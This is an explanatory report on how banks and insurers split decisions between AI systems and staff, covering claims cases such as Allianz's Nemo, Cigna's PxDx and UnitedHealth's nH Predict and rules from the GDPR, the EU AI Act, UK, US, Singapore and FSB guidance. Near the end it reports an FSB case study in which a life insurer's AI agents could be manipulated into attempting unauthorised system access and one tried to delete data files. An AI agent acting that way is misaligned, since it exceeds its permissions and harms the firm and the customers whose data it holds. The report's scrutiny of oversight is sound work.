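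The tool extracted financial data with "over 80% accuracy". If a loan decision depends on ten figures, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% accuracy, it is about 35%. Approvers who trust the figures will therefore often rely on at least one wrong one, and checking them all against the accounts uses up some of the time the tool saves. The tool also matched manual review at spotting inconsistencies and possible fraud in every test case, but this compares the AI with people working alone, so it doesn't show how well approvers do after reading the AI's output.

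The Asian Banker reports that the Singapore bank DBS has begun building a control layer for AI agents into workflows such as preparing credit memos and serving customers. A credit memo supports a lending decision but doesn't make it. The report doesn't specify when a DBS employee must approve an agent's work.

Banks can also use AI to monitor existing loans. The Financial Stability Board describes a large regional bank whose models raise an alert when a small business shows early signs of cash-flow trouble. In 2022 the models identified over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. The bank then contacted the firms and explored options such as a new repayment schedule. Staff work out the terms with the firms that the AI selects.

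The bank reports that more than 80% of the borrowers it identified as at risk avoided default, but some of them probably would have done so anyway. A model that flagged half of all borrowers would catch most of the bad loans, and most of the borrowers it flagged would still avoid default. To judge whether contacting borrowers helped, the bank would need to know what happened to similar borrowers it didn't contact.

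### Back-office work and payments

An AI agent that handles suppliers' bills might read an invoice, match it to the purchase order and prepare a payment instruction. In a cautious design, the agent has no access to the payment system, so an employee has to release the money. A less strict design lets the agent pay small bills itself but requires human approval for large ones. The Financial Stability Board lists both controls for agents that carry out financial transactions, and adds that firms should keep an audit trail. These are suggestions, so they aren't evidence of what most banks do.

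Keeping the agent out of the payment system also guards against large numbers of small payments that each fall under a limit, since an employee who has to release a thousand of them might wonder why there are so many. However, staff then have to release every payment, even a £40 stationery bill.

Banks have said more in public about where they are heading than about who approves which decisions. Finextra's *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* reports on a 2025 payments conference where speakers from BNY, a large US bank, and PayPal, a payments company, discussed their use of AI. BNY's speaker, Narayanan, said that most of the bank's uses were in-house and that it looked first for efficiency in its own operations. The account gives no example of an action that an agent takes or an employee approves.

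Juvariwala, from PayPal, described a move from human in the loop to human on the loop. In Finextra's summary, the human would provide "oversight but not direct intervention". By the causal test, people in that position are in command, not on the loop. His only concrete example was customer support, where a bot answers first and passes the customer to a person if necessary.

JPMorgan's plans are more ambitious. Derek Waldron, its chief analytics officer, has spoken about deploying agents in 2026 that can run on their own for hours. According to The Asian Banker, he also said that longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. Having staff approve an agent's finished document is a weak check, because the agent may already have done harm along the way, such as deleting a file.

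Some announcements describe pilots that banks expect to expand. One global bank in the Financial Stability Board's draft piloted a platform that gathers news, research and internal knowledge for managers who look after corporate clients, and helps them write proposals. Preparation time fell by about half, and the managers had around three times as much dialogue with clients. The bank expected to extend the platform to about 3,500 managers in the 2026 financial year. The draft presents the platform as support for managers, who still deal with clients themselves.

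In payments, the customer can also be the human in the loop. IT Finanzmagazin's *94 Prozent wollen Banktransaktionen von KI-Agenten selbst freigeben* (2026) reports that 94% of Europeans want to approve AI agents' bank transactions themselves, and that US banks are restricting access for agents they have not authorised. Customer approval protects against an agent that buys the wrong thing, but much less against scams, because a customer who believes the scammer will approve the payment. Banks therefore still need their own fraud checks. The 94% figure also doesn't show how people would respond to dozens of approval requests a month.

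Commonwealth Bank divides the screening of abusive payment messages between AI and staff. Some abusers send one-cent transfers so that they can put threats in the payment description. The bank reports that its AI has blocked more than a million abusive messages since 2020 and flags about 3,600 high-risk transactions a year for intervention. That is about ten a day, few enough for staff to read each one carefully.

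### How common is each arrangement?

Surveys suggest that agents are spreading through banks, but they say surprisingly little about who approves the agents' work.

IT Finanzmagazin's *Finanzinstitute setzen bei Agentic AI auf menschliche Kontrolle* (2026) reports a survey by Germany's Handelsblatt Research Institute of 159 decision-makers in banking and insurance. AI agents were most common in advice to private customers (37.7%), followed by business with corporate customers (32.1%) and IT (31.4%). Only 19.5% of respondents (about 31 people) reported using them against fraud, and 16.4% (about 26) for compliance. The article doesn't give the wording of the question, so "use" could include small pilots.

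Experts interviewed by the institute thought AI agents could prepare checks, spot anomalies and take over standardised processes, while qualified staff should make the final assessment of complex cases. The article's headline about human control is based on these interviews, as the survey figures don't cover the subject. The interviews describe what the experts think firms should do, so they don't show what share of firms actually require a person's approval, or for which decisions.

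In the interviews, Nils Abels, a board member at Hamburger Volksbank, a cooperative bank, said the greatest danger was trusting the technology too quickly, because a few good experiences can persuade employees that the results are always right. Hendrik Freund, board chair of Raiffeisenbank im Grabfeld, another cooperative bank, said that credit decisions must stay with the banks. He was talking about outsourcing, so his rule would still allow a bank's own model to approve a loan without human involvement.

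SPS, a Swiss technology company, paid for the study, whose title promotes outsourcing as a way to realise the potential of agents. In the study, 68% of respondents agreed that specialised partners could help banks and insurers introduce agents faster and more safely. Because this result suits the sponsor, I would give it less weight than the usage figures.

The consultancy Capgemini found in November 2025 that 10% of banks and insurers had agents running at scale, and that nearly half were creating jobs to supervise them. Those jobs could involve approving each action or reading a weekly report. Swisscom's *Digital benchmarking for Swiss and Liechtenstein private banking* counts projects instead of firms, so its results aren't directly comparable with Capgemini's. On average, agents ran 9% of the private banks' generative AI uses that were live or in a pilot.

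The Financial Stability Board, drawing on surveys and discussions with the industry, describes banks as adopting AI quickly in operations and risk management but more cautiously for core financial decisions in customer-facing work. This fits the cases above, in which AI mostly prepares business loans and a person decides. The description is a general impression, however, and doesn't give the share of decisions that wait for approval.

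These figures all depend on what counts as an agent. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, warn that the term has no clear definition and that there is no good way to measure the return on investment, and they advise readers to treat banks' claims of adoption with some skepticism. Commonwealth Bank's fraud system could be classified either way. The bank calls it agentic because it finds patterns and writes rules by itself. The Financial Stability Board's definition, as The Asian Banker reports it, refers to systems that often make decisions and act with limited human oversight, but this system can't put any rule into effect without an analyst. A survey that asked banks what happens to each type of decision when no employee responds would avoid the dispute over definitions and show how many banks actually keep a person in the loop.

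## How do insurers divide decisions between AI and staff?

Insurers commonly let software pay small claims but have a person confirm refusals. Suncorp, an Australian insurer, plans to work this way. iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process* reports that the company was about to use five AI agents for parts of the claims process, such as recording what happened. Kranthi Nekkalapu, an executive in Suncorp's AI practice, said the company wanted a "human gate", where every claim that an agent rejects may go through mandatory review.

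Nekkalapu gave an example of how hard these decisions can be. A storm fells a tree onto a retaining wall, the damage breaks a pipe, and water from the pipe ruins the carpets in a garage. Whether the policy covers the carpets can depend on whether the cause was the storm, the falling tree or the leak. He said Suncorp had developed a workflow of AI agents that does this work with 99% accuracy. At that rate, the workflow would get 100 of every 10,000 claims wrong. Handlers could catch the wrongful refusals at the gate, but wrongful payments would go out unless another rule stopped them.

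### Why refusals go to a person

*AI Oversight Isn't a Yes-or-No Question*, from Datos Insights, a consultancy that advises insurers, says one reason to oversee a decision more closely is that it is hard to undo, as with a coverage denial. In a narrow sense, though, a denial is easier to undo than a payment. The insurer can pay the claim later, but recovering £300 from a customer who has spent it may cost more than £300.

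Besides the harm that a delay can do, a wrongful refusal is difficult to correct because the customer has to act. The insurer can search its own accounts for overpayments, but it may never learn of a wrongful refusal unless the customer challenges it, and most customers don't. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) gives figures for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide US public health insurance, mainly to people over 65. These plans refused 3.2 million requests to authorise care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

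Wrongly refusing a £300 claim also hurts a household more than wrongly paying one hurts the insurer, which spreads the loss over thousands of premiums. This argument is weaker for fraud, because a criminal who learns what the software pays automatically can repeat the claim.

ProPublica reports that laws in many US states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons.

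Finally, refusing a claim saves the insurer money. The finance department will probably notice if a faulty model pays too much, but if the model refuses too many claims, the accounts look better for a while and nobody inside the company has an obvious reason to complain. A human reviewer only partly solves this problem, because the reviewer works for the same insurer.

An insurer's financial interest is different when someone else pays the claims. Many large US employers fund their own health plans and pay an insurer a fee to run them. Emerson (2026), in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*, reports that those two companies and four other employers accuse UnitedHealth of improperly approving claims in such plans. Software that approves claims too readily could cause the same harm, so automatic payment is a safe default only if the firm that automates it also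 pays for mistakes. NFP, a benefits consultancy, advises employers to check whether AI-based services could create liability risks.

### Allianz's claims for spoiled food

Some insurers have a person approve payments as well. Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims of up to AUD 500 for food that spoils in a power cut. These claims are simple, but thousands can arrive after a storm, when handlers are busy with damaged houses.

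In Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven AI agents process a claim and an employee makes the payment decision. The example is a customer called Laura, who claims online for AUD 250 of food lost in a 20-hour power cut. A planner agent starts the process, and a cyber agent monitors data security. The coverage agent checks that Laura's policy covers spoiled food, the weather agent looks for a weather event that matches her claim, and a fraud agent checks for signs of fraud. A payout agent calculates the amount. The audit agent reviews the process and summarises the other agents' decisions for the employee.

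The agents finish in under five minutes, but Laura gets no money until the employee acts, so a person is in the loop even when the amount is only AUD 250. Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services, said payout decisions are "never automated" by design.

Allianz reports that Nemo cut processing and settlement time by 80%, from four days or more to a day or even hours. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, last updated in March 2026, gives a larger improvement for claims under AUD 500, from around seven days to less than one. The two accounts may use different baselines. Most of the time a claim still takes must pass after the agents finish, while the claim waits for an employee or the payment goes through. Allianz doesn't say how long employees spend on each claim or how often they disagree with the agents, which would help to show what their approval adds.

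Because the employee works from the AI's summary, they would have to check the underlying data to find some mistakes, such as a storm in the wrong suburb. Allianz has dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with the actual outcomes of claims, and trains staff to challenge the AI's recommendations. The dashboards depend on that training, because if employees accept nearly every recommendation, outcomes will match the AI's outputs even where both are wrong.

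According to the March 2026 account, potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. This is consistent with Janssen's statement if one employee can approve a routine payment and a more experienced one looks at a possible rejection. Nemo would then treat rejections more cautiously than payments, as Suncorp's planned gate would, but a person would be involved in both.

### Payments that nobody approves

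At Allianz's pet insurance business in Germany, customers upload a vet's invoice, and software reads it, checks details such as the date and policy number, and compares them with the policy. If the result is uncertain, the claim goes to an employee. In 2025 Allianz processed 49.7% of these claims fully automatically and paid simple ones within a few hours.

Allianz still says its AI is subject to "human-in-the-loop oversight", which it defines as designated people monitoring the AI and being able to intervene or correct outcomes. By the causal test, this definition describes human-on-the-loop oversight. Allianz therefore uses the same phrase for an Australian insurance claim that an employee must approve and a German one that no employee has to look at.

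Lemonade, a US insurer that sells mainly through its app, automates a similar share. Dimension Labs' *Lemonade Insurance Analysis* cites company disclosures that Lemonade's AI persona "Jim" takes 96% of first reports of a loss and that about 55% of claims involve no human. Quartr's *Lemonade (LMND) Investor presentation summary* reports that more than half of claims are automated and more than half are paid instantly. These similar shares suggest that most automated outcomes are payments, though some could be refusals.

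These percentages are shares of the number of claims, not of the money paid out. Insurers tend to automate the simplest claims, which are often small, so a company that automates half its claims may still have staff decide the ones that make up most of its payouts.

Lemonade's financial results are a poor test of whether its software decides claims correctly. Dimension Labs reports that the company's gross loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims, fell from 78% in the first quarter of 2025 to 52% in the fourth. Better pricing, milder weather, dropping risky customers, or paying people less than their policies promise could all produce such a fall. Reopening a random sample of automated claims, including any that the software paid only in part, would be a better test.

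### Accepting new customers

Underwriting, the decision whether to insure someone and at what price, also has layered oversight. The Financial Stability Board reports that insurers are gradually replacing or supplementing older rule-based systems with AI, and are increasingly using it in both underwriting and claims.

An insurer's system might automatically accept a healthy 34-year-old's application for £200,000 of life cover at the standard price. If a 52-year-old with diabetes asks for £600,000, the system might send the case to an underwriter, which the industry calls a referral. If that underwriter's authority limit, the most they can accept alone, is £500,000, a senior colleague has to approve the policy. Datos Insights gives a simpler example of a human in the loop, in which an underwriter reviews an AI's risk score before issuing a quote.

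The insurer has a strong reason to review acceptances here, since one bad acceptance could cost it £600,000. Refusals may get less attention. An applicant who is refused a quote online will probably try another insurer and may never find out whether the first one made a mistake.

### Cigna's doctors and PxDx

In US health insurance, the main disputes are over refusals that a doctor signed. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") checks whether the treatment on a bill is one that Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the claim can go to a company doctor as a proposed refusal.

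ProPublica's 2023 investigation found that Cigna's doctors could reject these claims without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said, "We literally click and submit," adding that 50 refusals took 10 seconds.

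These doctors were in the loop by the causal test. But nobody can consider 50 patients' circumstances in 10 seconds, so on this account the software in practice made the decisions.

Cigna disputes ProPublica's article, calling it "misleading and inflammatory", according to Hilton (2025) in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The company said PxDx is a simple process for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments, and doesn't use AI or an algorithm. It also said that the review takes place after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra even if Cigna refuses the claim.

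This defence is partly reasonable, because some mismatches, such as a test with the wrong code, are clear from the bill, and a doctor who opened the file might learn nothing more. But a bill doesn't show why a doctor ordered an unusual test for a particular patient. That reason is in the medical record, and under Cigna's plans a medical director was supposed to decide whether care was necessary.

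Patients sued in California in July 2023. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's argument that its use of PxDx met this requirement, finding that the plan's wording didn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". But three of the patients lacked standing because, according to a Cigna medical officer, PxDx hadn't refused their claims. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge also dismissed the legal claims for denied benefits, but let the plaintiffs amend them. The claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members went ahead.

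That ruling decided only whether the allegations could support a case, so it didn't settle what Cigna's doctors did. Two named plaintiffs remain after a third left in August 2026, according to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In the same document, both sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their request to represent a wider class by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses.

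### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The nH Predict case concerns older patients who need care after a hospital stay. The software, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate leads a class action alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care.

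UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process in which a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, may approve a stay but may not refuse one. If the coordinator can't establish that the stay is medically necessary, a medical director, who is a licensed physician, decides without relying on the nH Predict tool. The subsidiary has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. A spokesperson for Optum, another part of UnitedHealth, described the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need and said that the lawsuit "has no merit", according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

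Even on UnitedHealth's account, the software can affect what happens to a patient. Coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a stay is still necessary. If it predicts a 17-day stay, the coordinator might schedule a review for around day 17 and then refer the case to a doctor. The doctor may never see the prediction, but it has helped determine when the patient's cover comes into question. UnitedHealth says coordinators remain responsible for the schedule and use their own clinical judgment.

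Staff may have been under pressure when making that judgment. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes a report by the health news outlet STAT, which cited internal documents setting a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to an average over many patients, staff had more freedom in each case. Potter adds that employees who missed the target risked discipline, which would give a coordinator a reason to agree with the software even when a patient needs a longer stay.

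The best-known figure in the case, a "90% error rate", is based only on refusals that patients appealed. The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, or about two for every 1,000 refusals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many of the other refusals were wrong.

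A US Senate investigation in 2024 found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). UnitedHealth introduced both at the same time, so it is unclear whether the software or naviHealth's management of claims caused the increase.

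In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims proceed. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the lawsuit may not settle whether patients like Lokken needed more care. The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. These records could show whether staff were free to disagree with the software.

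The plaintiffs also argue that customers overpaid for their policies because they didn't get the claims review they were promised (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class and set an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. Humana, which also used naviHealth's tool, faces a similar class action.

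### State laws that require a clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI, an algorithm or other software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, has to make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, so signing off on the software's output isn't enough. The insurer's software may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients. Since the law covers software in general, an insurer probably couldn't avoid it by arguing, as Cigna does of PxDx, that its system isn't AI.

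Other states word their laws differently. Since September 2025, Texas has barred firms that review the necessity of care from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, only stops an algorithm from being the sole basis for a refusal, so a doctor's quick agreement might be enough to comply. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal individually, using independent medical judgment and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

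None of these four laws sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per day. A doctor who confirms 40 refusals an hour has 90 seconds for each, which may be enough to review a request for a duplicate scan but not a 60-page rehabilitation record. The new provisions also don't require doctors to form a view before they see the software's recommendation. An average of 1.2 seconds per case would be strong evidence that a doctor hadn't considered anyone's medical history, but a regulator would first have to obtain the timings.

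Many patients are outside these laws. Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, and it largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. So a Californian in the same kind of plan as Gene Lokken probably couldn't rely on SB 1120.

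## What do laws and supervisors require of the human?

California and a few other US states require a clinician to make the decision when a health insurer wants to refuse care. Few other rules in finance require as much human involvement in each decision. Some rules give customers a right to have an employee reconsider an automated decision. Others make the firm assign trained people to supervise a system, but let individual decisions take effect without their approval. Many simply hold the firm responsible for the result, however it divides the work between software and staff.

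Suppose a bank's model scores a credit card application below the lower cut-off, and the bank refuses it without any employee seeing it. In the EU and the UK, the applicant can ask for a person to review the refusal. In the US, a federal rule against credit discrimination, Regulation B, entitles the applicant to the bank's main reasons but not to a human review.

### When EU law gives a customer a human decision

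Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It is less clear whether refusing a €300 insurance claim for a ruined carpet qualifies.

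A firm can automate a significant decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, a law authorises it, or the customer has explicitly consented. When the firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the customer get a person to intervene, give their side and contest the result. That person is on the loop because the automated decision has already taken effect. If none of these conditions is met, a person must take a real part in the decision before it takes effect, which puts them in the loop.

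Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "refuse" on every low score. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant information. On that reading, a decision would still be solely automated if the reviewer spent 1.2 seconds on each case, as ProPublica reported Cigna's doctors did.

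The *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 extended Article 22 of the GDPR to companies that never deal with the applicant. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. The agency answered only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, wouldn't have to.

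Adding an employee at the bank therefore doesn't settle whether Article 22 applies, because that depends on how much the employee relies on the score. A low override rate is weak evidence either way, since a good underwriter will often agree with a good model. Records showing that underwriters noted other facts about the applicant, such as a new job, and sometimes approved a loan because of them would be stronger evidence that they used their own judgment.

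Customers also need to know how a decision was made before they can contest it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The same court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. A mathematical formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. The credit agency must give any information it considers a trade secret to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. The judgment also matters for human review, because an employee who can't explain a refusal is poorly placed to reconsider it.

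Two newer EU laws avoid the argument over "solely". A revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. If a creditworthiness assessment involves any automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision. The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation goes further. From July 2027, banks will be able to use AI when deciding whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer, but only with "meaningful human intervention" in each decision. A bank that now closes suspicious accounts automatically may have to have a person approve each closure.

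### Trained supervisors under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by use and imposes its main duties on uses it classes as high-risk. In finance, the high-risk uses are assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The act exempts AI that detects financial fraud from the credit category.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it or puts its own name on it, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias. The article requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies people remotely by their bodies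 or faces, so lenders don't need a second underwriter.

Article 26 covers the firm that uses the system. A bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months in most cases, and tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI on them. A bank that complies with existing rules on internal governance also meets the act's monitoring duty. A bank that builds its own credit model must comply with both articles.

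Neither article requires a person to approve a loan refusal before it takes effect. A bank could refuse thousands of people automatically, as long as a trained employee supervises the results effectively and can intervene. The applicant's right to human intervention comes instead from the GDPR and the consumer credit rules.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments to the AI Act that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. The delay doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

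Most of an insurer's AI falls outside the high-risk list, including the systems that handle claims, detect fraud and set car insurance prices. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors, addressed these systems in an opinion of August 2025. The opinion interprets existing insurance law and adds no new duties. EIOPA expects insurers to assess the risk of each use and match their controls to it, with human oversight throughout the system's life. Insurers stay responsible for systems they bought. The opinion doesn't set an amount above which a person must approve a claim.

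| Use in the EU | High-risk under the AI Act? | How a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's credit card application | Yes | Trained overseer from December 2027, and review at the applicant's request now |
| Scoring a limited company's loan application | No | The bank decides, under its general duty to manage risk |
| Pricing a person's life insurance | Yes | Trained overseer from December 2027, and GDPR review if software alone makes a significant decision |
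| Pricing car insurance | No | Oversight in proportion to the risk, under EIOPA's opinion |
| Refusing a home insurance claim | No | As for car insurance, with GDPR review if the effect on the customer is significant |
| Blocking a card payment as suspected fraud | No | GDPR review if the effect on the customer is significant |

The gaps follow from how lawmakers drew the categories, which don't always match the harm. The AI Act has stricter rules for credit card decisions than for home insurance claims, even though a family whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for rebuilding their kitchen may lose more than someone who can't get a second credit card.

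### The UK's named senior managers

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The main data protection changes in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect in February 2026. They let a firm make significant automated decisions on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. The firm must then tell the customer about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. The act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". When judging whether a person was meaningfully involved, a firm must consider how far profiling produced the decision.

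Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health information. An insurer whose software rejected a life insurance applicant because of diabetes would generally need the applicant's explicit consent or a specific legal basis. A car lender using only income and repayment history would not, and it no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the loan contract. Customers who want a person to review the decision still have to request it.

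Financial regulation makes named people responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each bank and insurer must assign its main activities to regulator-approved senior managers. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can act against that manager personally, but they must show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The head of claims doesn't have to look at each payment, but after a run of wrongful refusals, the regulator could ask that manager who set the AI's limits, how the insurer tested it, and what happened when customers began to complain.

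These rules don't mention AI. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, to clarify how the rules apply to AI. The committee wanted guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need about AI systems that could harm customers. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* refers to its existing principles for managing model risk. Those principles make a senior manager accountable for the overall framework at banks that use their own models to calculate capital.

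In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, but no new rulebook. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the guidance as helping firms apply the existing framework to AI.

A month later, the FCA published a web page on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the regulator's main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, rather than only give information. Some of these products may need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they develop. For example, a budgeting app that suggests a cheaper loan could need authorisation if its agent began applying for the loan. The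 app's developer might then have to meet the regulator's standards for the first time.

The FCA has reminded firms that obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when it uses AI agents (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). Earlier that year, the FCA's chief executive called for agentic systems to have "the right human oversight" in a speech quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon (2026). The phrase doesn't specify whether humans should approve actions or supervise them, so each firm has to decide.

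### Guidance in the US and Singapore

US bank supervisors have traditionally focused more on the model than on the person overseeing it. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation revised their 2011 model-risk guidance. Under the guidance, banks test models before and during use and subject them to "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the knowledge and standing to get a model changed. Those reviewers are mostly in command or auditing afterwards, and the guidance does not require a person to approve a loan before it is made.

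The revised guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. A bank can apply the guidance to a conventional credit-scoring model, but has to rely on its general risk management for an agent that drafts the credit memo. Examiners may still ask who approves the agent's work, because the OCC's examination framework covers both in-the-loop and on-the-loop controls.

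State regulators supervise US insurers. Their national association, the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half of the states had issued it by the end of 2025. The bulletin says that decisions made with AI must comply with existing laws on unfair trade practices and claims handling, and that each insurer should have a written programme for governing its AI. How strong the controls should be depends partly on how much humans are involved in the final decision. The bulletin doesn't forbid insurers from letting software refuse claims alone, but an insurer that does so should therefore have stricter testing than one whose claims handlers decide.

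The bulletin's text didn't change in 2026, but a group of states began trying out a common set of questions for examining insurers' AI. These questions could matter more to an insurer than new wording would, because a written programme is easy to produce, but an examiner who asks which systems refuse claims without human involvement needs a specific answer.

In Singapore, MAS issued its guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They take effect in phases, and MAS plans a separate consultation on AI agents in 2027. Breaking a MAS guideline isn't an offence, but how well a firm follows it can affect how MAS views the firm's risk.

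In the draft of November 2025, MAS proposed that firms keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. Reliance includes the AI's autonomy and the extent of human involvement. An agent that pays claims on its own would get a higher rating, and need stronger controls, than the same agent preparing payments for a handler. Adding an approval step could lower the rating, so firms have a reason to present even cursory approval as human involvement. Until MAS has consulted on agents, its non-binding SAFR white paper remains the more detailed description of how to route their actions.

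### What changed in the Financial Stability Board's final text

The Financial Stability Board's sound practices are voluntary. However, *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, describes them as likely to influence supervisors and advises firms to compare their governance with them.

The Financial Stability Board's final report of October 2026 is firmer about approval by a person than its June draft. The draft listed steps that firms take with AI agents, including requiring approval "at appropriate checkpoints", for example for high-risk actions and steps outside the scope that people first set for the agent. Under the final report, according to The Express Tribune, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for approval and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. A firm could have met the draft's wording by deciding on checkpoints case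 by case, but triggers have to exist before the agent acts so that the firm's systems can apply them.

The report doesn't give figures for these triggers. The June draft suggested human approval or dual authorisation when agents carry out financial transactions "above a certain value", which the firm would set. The Express Tribune's account of the revisions mentions no change to this advice or to the draft's description of human in command.

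The board dropped one suggestion from the draft, which was to adapt human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final report instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement. A manager who gives a new claims handler more authority after three good months assumes that the handler will deal sensibly with an odd case. An agent's good record on ordinary claims is weaker evidence of that. Calling the agent an employee could also suggest that it can take the blame.

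A case study in the final report supports the caution. As Turner describes it, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. An approval gate on payments wouldn't have caught either attempt, because neither was a payment.

### The dispute over approving single outputs

Some of the strongest doubts about human approval come from bank supervisors. In May 2026 the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage generative AI. They wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before generative AI.

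Suppose a bank uses generative AI to write credit memos, and an employee signs each one. If the AI regularly leaves out applicants' overdrafts, the employee might correct some memos and miss others, and nobody would fix the cause. Someone responsible for the whole process would have a reason to compare memos with bank records, find the pattern and stop the system until engineers repaired it.
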